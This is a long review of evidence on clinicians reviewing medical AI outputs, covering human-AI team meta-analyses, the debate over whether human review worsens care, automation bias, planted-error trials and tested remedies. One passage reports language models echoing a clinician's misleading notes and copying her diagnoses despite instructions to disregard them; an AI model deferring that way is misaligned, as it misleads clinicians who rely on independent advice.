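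Workload also matters. A clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day from an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases will see an error about once every 20 working days. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) expect that automating the easy cases would leave clinicians with only the hardest ones and make them complacent and less skilled, but they don't measure these effects.

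### Teams compared with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether people improve on AI. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, drawn from 74 of the 5,126 papers screened. Each experiment had to report results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

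| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better of the two, adding a person made the results worse.

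In two experiments from the same research group, the AI alone was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. Because the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference came from how often people corrected its errors (c) and how often they changed its correct answers to wrong ones (h). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

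Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the team's results, but the kind of task did. Teams lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), as a clinician does when grading a nodule. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = +0.19) but could have been due to chance. A small medical study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, had a result in the same direction. Health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of the ratings for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for physicians' own texts and 53.3% for unrevised AI drafts.

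Results varied widely around these averages. In the comparison with the better member, nearly 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the losses, since journals would be more likely to favour studies in which teamwork succeeded. But the experiments may not represent how hospitals use AI, and they ended before most of today's language models existed.

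Liu and others published a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics reports the conclusion that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This is limited evidence against clinician review, because the teams may have performed as well as the AI.

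In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of separating sick patients from healthy ones, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Yet access to the AI brought no average improvement, because the radiologists gave its results too little weight. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with language models did not consistently beat the AI alone. The quality of documentation improved, but about 26–36% of the outputs still contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

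These results are compatible with the more positive finding by Strong and colleagues that most studies report benefits for human-AI teams. Many of those studies compared the team only with a clinician working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found a clear gain in that comparison.

### The argument that review will make care worse

Ezekiel Emanuel wrote the *JAMA* essay mentioned earlier, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has four steps:

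1. AI already matches or beats physicians at several core tasks, including diagnosis.
2. Once AI alone is better than people alone, it is also better than a team of the two. Physicians distrust algorithms and override good advice.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skill.
4. Keeping a human in the loop will therefore probably worsen care, and autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

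epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Much of the support for the first step comes from three comparisons. Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients, prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated encounters, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Support for the second step comes from the meta-analyses and from a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, against 76%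 for physicians using GPT-4.

Three of the four authors have financial ties to the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. It also objects that a press release called the essay a peer-reviewed study when it is an opinion piece. Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Such interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't determine whether the argument is right.

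In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel says that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The last row of the first table is consistent with this. With c = 50% and h = 2%, the review raises the error rate about twentyfold. Even a clinician who caught every AI error would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 1,000 to lower the error rate.

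But none of the three comparisons involves an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. On o3's complex cases, e was about 40%, so review would lower the error rate as long as c was more than 1.5 times h. Physicians might still not meet that condition, since they did so badly on the same kind of case by themselves. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people who are much worse than the AI at a task may be unable to tell which of its answers to change. Testing the separate claim about near-perfect AI would take far more cases. To be 95% confident that an AI errs less than once in 1,000 cases, researchers would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error.

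### Simulated cases, old models and rare failures

Nearly all the data behind the essay come from written cases and simulated tasks. According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies weren't of real-world medicine. The reader who commented under Prasad's post says that in such studies an expert has already assembled and checked the facts. A physician then has little to add, but in a real clinic she may be the only one trying to establish what is true.

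Wachter raised a similar objection, citing an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary. In a reply that Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler say the Oxford participants were relaying someone else's case and garbled it, turning "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache. They argue that a patient talking directly to the AI wouldn't make that mistake. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of autonomous AI. However, they cite AMIE as evidence that AI can gather information well, even though the patients it interviewed were actors.

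Their best counterexample is a study of 461 real visits in which the AI held a structured online chat with each patient and then recommended treatment. The physicians, who saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, made worse ones. This shows that AI can sometimes do better when it has gathered the facts itself. But the physicians may not have reviewed the AI's recommendations carefully, and the study compared the quality of recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

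Both sides of the argument rely on studies of older models. The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones the essay relies on. Newer models probably strengthen the first step of the argument. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports that a new Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Newer models do much less to support the second step, because a study of a new model by itself measures e, while measuring c and h requires studying clinicians working with that model.

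An AI that is accurate on average can also make rare, dangerous errors. The essay acknowledges that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on intermittent irregular heart rhythms and cases with atypical features, and that language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. Toma and Yusupov describe a test of five leading models on one head scan, in which one model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. Treatment that helps with a blockage can be disastrous with a bleed. One scan is too few to estimate an error rate, but if a clinician reliably catches such errors, her review could be worthwhile even if it adds a considerable number of minor ones.

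### How physicians replied

Some critics accept much of the claim about accuracy. Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-prepared facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. According to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, Adam Rodman, who defends physicians' accountability for treatment decisions, has said that in several trials clinicians using AI did not outperform AI alone. Prasad finds it plausible that doctors will worsen outcomes by overriding AI, though he sees little value in arguing over predictions.

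Others think the essay defines medicine too narrowly. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said Emanuel might be right about the tasks but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen, who do more than open doors. A hotel may notice what else its doorman did only after replacing him with an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that keeping doormen doesn't kill anybody, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. But that figure is for doctors' own diagnoses, and a doctor who often errs alone may still catch some of an AI's errors.

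In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji questions whether the essay's evidence measures better care, since scores on measurable steps of care can improve without care itself improving. He argues that some of these measures are strongly linked to patients' outcomes, while others came into wide use despite weak evidence of benefit. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The same objection applies to the case for human review, which also rests mostly on scores for individual tasks.

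Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds such studies back, and that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients today.

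## Why clinicians accept wrong AI advice and reject right advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, lowers a clinician's error detection rate. Algorithm aversion raises the harmful override rate because people with this bias tend to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate.

The same group of clinicians can both trust wrong AI outputs and distrust correct ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rated how far they would rely on the outputs of two versions of a language model. They trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times when the model could not use tools, compared with 49 times and five times when it could. Changing the software reduced unwarranted distrust much more than unwarranted trust.

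### How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call omission and commission errors. An endocrinologist makes an omission error if thyroid software fails to flag a cancer and she looks no further. She makes a commission error if the software flags a harmless cyst and she orders a biopsy because of the warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of a problem or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

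The same report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. None of them was treating a patient, but a clinic also adds effort if accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it requires filling in a form.

Checking a language model's text can be most of the work of using it. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo divides this into three steps: checking that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows for this patient. A doctor can do the first step in a minute, but doing the last one properly may require her to work through the evidence herself, in which case the AI has saved her very little work.

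Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers can measure how far a person moves towards a piece of advice when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

For example, suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's figure. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate. It is a problem when a clinician moves as far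 towards bad advice as towards good.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI's figures on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall, and its figure had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong AI figure. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6–11%. More experienced and more self-assured experts relied on the AI less.

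A clinician who sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case has no initial answer of her own to revise. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when the recommendation included an explanation.

Time pressure has less consistent effects. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The experts relied on the AI more when they had to hurry, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct estimate because of a wrong AI figure. When they did so under time pressure, their final answers were further from the truth. Other research on automation has found that people sometimes rely on it less when time is short.

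When an AI is accurate, falling vigilance is probably the most worrying reason clinicians accept its errors, and the one with the least evidence. A clinician who rarely sees an AI error can skip a few checks without consequence, which makes it easier to skip more. The registration of a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, as reproduced by MedPath, lists reduced vigilance, fatigue and time constraints among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary them. To measure the effect of rare errors, researchers would have to watch clinicians review hundreds or thousands of mostly correct outputs, and the experiments below are far too short for that.

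### Why clinicians reject right advice

A clinician may reject advice because she knows something the AI doesn't. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, by Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 61 British heart specialists described what they would do if an AI contradicted their diagnosis. Most would keep their own view for now and order another test, recheck the data or ask a colleague. They thought disagreements arose mainly because the AI could not consider the patient's history and other illnesses.

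The cardiologists said they would need to be 65–69% confident in their own diagnosis to disregard the AI. Those who trusted AI more set a higher threshold, which seems a sensible way to weigh two opinions, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical. The level of the threshold is odder. If an AI is right in 90% of such cases, a cardiologist who is 70% sure of a different answer should usually defer to it, unless she has information that it lacks. Using the same threshold for every AI would lead her to reject too much advice from a good system and accept too much from a poor one.

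The same paper compared cardiologists' readings of heart ultrasounds with an AI's in 854 patients from a trial. The readings agreed in 512 cases and disagreed in 113, and in most of the others the AI rejected the images as too poor to read. In 77 of the disagreements, the cardiologist read the scan as positive and the AI read it as low risk. These figures measure how often a clinician has to choose between conflicting readings, but not how often she chooses correctly.

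False alarms can also lead clinicians to dismiss warnings. When most alarms are false, as in the thyroid clinic described earlier, an endocrinologist who ignores one is usually right. That makes it harder for her to take the next one seriously, even though it may indicate cancer.

Clinicians sometimes gain almost nothing from access to AI that outperforms them. In the trial mentioned earlier, GPT-4 alone far outscored physicians who used it. Those physicians scored only two points higher than colleagues without it, according to Toma and Yusupov. The scores don't show whether physicians saw the right answer and rejected it or never asked the question that would have produced it, although people often cite the trial as evidence of algorithm aversion.

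### Experiments with planted errors

A planted error is a wrong AI output that researchers insert on purpose to see whether the clinician catches it. Two experiments published in 2023 drew wide attention in medicine to whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice. In one, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the other, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

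Qazi and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial of 44 physicians mentioned earlier. The physicians, all from Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, along with their usual resources. The researchers gave one group correct recommendations for all six cases and inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six.

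After statistical adjustment, physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

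The trial had no group that worked without AI. It therefore shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that those with the flawed AI did worse than they would have done alone.

A study of junior clinicians measured error detection more directly. According to Ashoo, they looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters and found only 15.8% of them. About one in eight found none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher, so hospitals may not be able to rely on staff to catch more errors in the most serious cases.

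#### An AI that stops working

An AI that has worked well in a clinic may start to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. According to the summary in Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

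These figures show both kinds of failure. While the AI was right 90% of the time, physicians who used it were right only about 81% of the time, so they must have changed at least one in ten of its correct answers to wrong ones. At the end, every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of about 58% was also the share of AI errors they corrected. They let the rest through, even though the best policy by then was to ignore the AI completely.

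Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said so. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and the task involved a single skill. Most real systems don't collapse so abruptly, and a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

#### Wrong labels and contrary evidence

Unlike the experiments so far, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) let physicians see what happened to each patient. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. They were told that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to whether the drug worked. In the first experiment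 it worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did not work for anyone.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
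| Judged effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug had a considerable effect. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway.

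The labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left very few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Clinicians have similar trouble learning whether a thyroid nodule graded as benign really is benign, because it may get no further check.

In *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), an interview with Digital Health Insights, Vinas attributes the result partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it doesn't. The article calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. As the paper points out, most doctors learn to work within tested classifications and not to challenge them without a strong reason. The participants were not told that this classification was untested. They also lacked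 the patient histories and examination findings they would have in practice.

### Automation bias or the effect of any wrong information?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu reply in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026) that any wrong information would cause the harm seen in such experiments. A colleague's confident mistake or a mislabelled blood sample can also lead a good doctor to the wrong diagnosis. On this view, AI may not be a special case, and making doctors uniformly suspicious of it is the wrong response.

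Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues received advice from ChatGPT, so the trial measured the difference between right and wrong advice from one source. It can't show whether clinicians are more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes from an AI. Its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias", but that would have required another group that received the same wrong advice from a person.

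An older experiment by Gaube and colleagues did vary the stated source of the advice. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all of the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Vinas and colleagues provide some indirect support too. They had previously run nearly the same task with members of the public, without presenting the labels as an AI's work, and found the same pattern.

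A little evidence suggests that the source of the advice does matter. In the data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people, those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. Vinas and colleagues expected the same of their physicians, but neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the AI in their study made a significant difference.

A cleaner test would give physicians the same cases with either right or wrong advice, and attribute the same advice to an AI for some physicians and to a colleague for others. Another group would get no advice. Suppose physicians score 80% without advice and 65% with wrong advice from a colleague. If they also score 65% when the same wrong advice is labeled as coming from an AI, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If they score 55%, 10 of the 25 points lost are due to the AI label.

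The groups given correct advice matter as well. If the AI label makes physicians follow both right and wrong advice more often, they are giving the AI more weight than a colleague, which could be sensible if the AI is the better adviser. The extra weight is a bias only if it exceeds what the AI's accuracy justifies. The test would also miss any effect of the software beyond its label. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the concern that fluent, assured text from language models conveys more confidence than the content warrants, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

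The reason a clinician followed bad advice matters for choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to the patient. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a clinician corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 4.4%. A warning to distrust the AI might lead her to correct 60% of its errors but also to override 4% of its correct outputs. The final error rate would then be 5.8%, worse than the AI alone. A useful remedy has to make her more suspicious of the wrong outputs without making her more suspicious of the correct ones.

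### Tests of remedies

#### Warnings attached to individual cases

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without limiting their options. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training. They all diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw two nudges. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, shown to set expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the results from three language models.

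The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), the most encouraging result for any remedy here. It fits the argument against uniform suspicion because the traffic light pointed to particular cases. The trial does not show which of the two cues helped, or whether physicians caught more errors, kept more correct advice, or both.

The study may also overstate how much the traffic light would help in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. Real errors often come from misleading or missing information in the case, which could lead all four models to the same wrong answer and turn the light green.

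#### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Neely reports that it brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound study, although it should help if anchoring on the first answer is part of the problem. In the final block, physicians who formed their own view first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 participants, much of that gap could be due to chance.

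One possible explanation is that giving a first answer protects clinicians only when they have good reason to believe that answer. Someone unsure of a faint heart murmur may drop her answer as soon as the AI disagrees. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts held on to their first answers more firmly when they were experienced and confident. Forcing clinicians to answer first may therefore mostly help those who least need it, but nobody has tested that directly.

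#### Explanations

An explanation should let a clinician check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

The format of AI advice seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

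| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was wrong | Gain over no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first in list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 (not significant) |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

The radiologists agreed with most of the wrong first choices on the ranked list, even though doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking about what is missing from it.

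The researchers also conclude that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. The explanations did help compared with the list, but radiologists given only a diagnosis agreed with wrong answers about as often as those given step-by-step explanations. The step-by-step group did better partly because its advice was more accurate and partly because it rejected fewer correct diagnoses. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though that removed many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

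#### Hiding doubtful outputs

Another approach is to withhold an output that is likely to be wrong and tell the clinician to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause. These are the results for the predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly all of them wrong:

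| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. For respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unneeded one.

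Most of the loss in accuracy came from the 181 clinicians who had never used such tools. Among the 78 who had, hiding the wrong predictions brought accuracy back to its original level. Their experience with AI might explain this, but that group also had more physicians and older people. The test also favored the method because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while software in a hospital has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong.

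#### Training

Every participant in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the same 20-hour AI course, and they were still quite prone to error. Ashoo reads the trial as showing that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but it had no untrained group for comparison. Vinas instead recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced causal illusion in other research, but her own experiments did not test it on physicians.

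### What vignettes cannot show

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases. Accepting a wrong answer to a written case harms no patient. Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may feel more pressure to be right when treating real patients, which could change how much they rely on AI. It is hard to predict whether they would rely on it more or less, because a doctor who is answerable for the result may check more carefully but may also have less time per case than the participants had.

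Planted errors are also much more common than the errors of a good system. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in the 2023 experiment, in half the cases in both of Qazi's trials, and eventually in every case in the heart-sound study. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen people, but a hospital should not expect the same average loss. If wrong advice lowers the score by 28 points in each case where it occurs, an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases would lower the average score by about half a point, and its correct advice could easily make up for that.

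These experiments may overestimate how many errors clinicians would catch in practice. A participant who meets three errors in six cases may well become suspicious, which is less likely for a clinician who meets one error in 1,000 outputs. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A hospital that wants to know how often its own staff catch errors has to plant errors that resemble those its software makes, and mix them into ordinary work.

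At least one trial suggests that clinicians behave differently in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors were simply adopting what the chatbot wrote by comparing their clinical notes with those of doctors who worked without it. If they were, the notes should have differed. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence against direct copying. It is good evidence against copying on a large scale, but doctors who never read the chatbot's output would have produced the same result, and comparing whole sets of notes would probably miss a few wrong statements that a doctor had accepted.

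## Where in the workflow the clinician reviews the AI

In most of the experiments so far, clinicians saw an AI answer and could accept or reject it. A hospital can also have clinicians answer first, alert them only when the AI detects a possible mistake, send them only some of the cases, or ask them to sign off on a consultation the AI has already conducted. Each arrangement gives clinicians different information and lets different errors through.

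| Arrangement | What the clinician sees, and when | What she can change | Errors most likely to slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's answer, before she has formed her own | The whole decision | Wrong AI answers that she adopts |
| Clinician first | The case alone, then the AI's answer | Her first answer | Errors that she and the AI share, and right advice that she rejects |
| Background check | The case alone, then an alert if the AI suspects a mistake | Her answer, after an alert | Mistakes that trigger no alert, and alerts that she wrongly dismisses |
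| Sorting | Only the cases that the AI passes on | Those cases only | Confident AI errors in cases that she never sees |
| Sign-off | A transcript, a summary and a proposed plan, after the conversation has ended | The summary, the plan and the message to the patient | Facts that the AI never asked about, and errors in the summary |

### AI first or clinician first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. In the trial, 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One randomly assigned group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The system could also summarise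 where the physician and the AI disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Both groups scored significantly higher than physicians without AI, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be chance, because the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient.

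The 75% for physicians without AI comes from the clinician-first group's own first answers, not a separate group's. The clinician-first group's gain therefore includes whatever the physicians would have gained just by looking at the case again. After these physicians saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI's opinion was also less independent when the clinician went first. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. They had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who sees her own diagnoses on the list may take this as confirmation when the model has partly copied her.

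In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of language models, with either expert or misleading notes from a clinician. Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models repeated what the notes contained. Misleading notes lowered that share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

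A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI store its answer before it receives the clinician's, then showing her the stored answer after she has committed to her own. Everett and colleagues' system couldn't do this, because physicians pasted in the case and their answers together.

Recording the clinician's first answer also lets a hospital count how often clinicians change their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw the AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so wrong advice can't have caused the change. When clinicians rejected a conflicting AI diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases.

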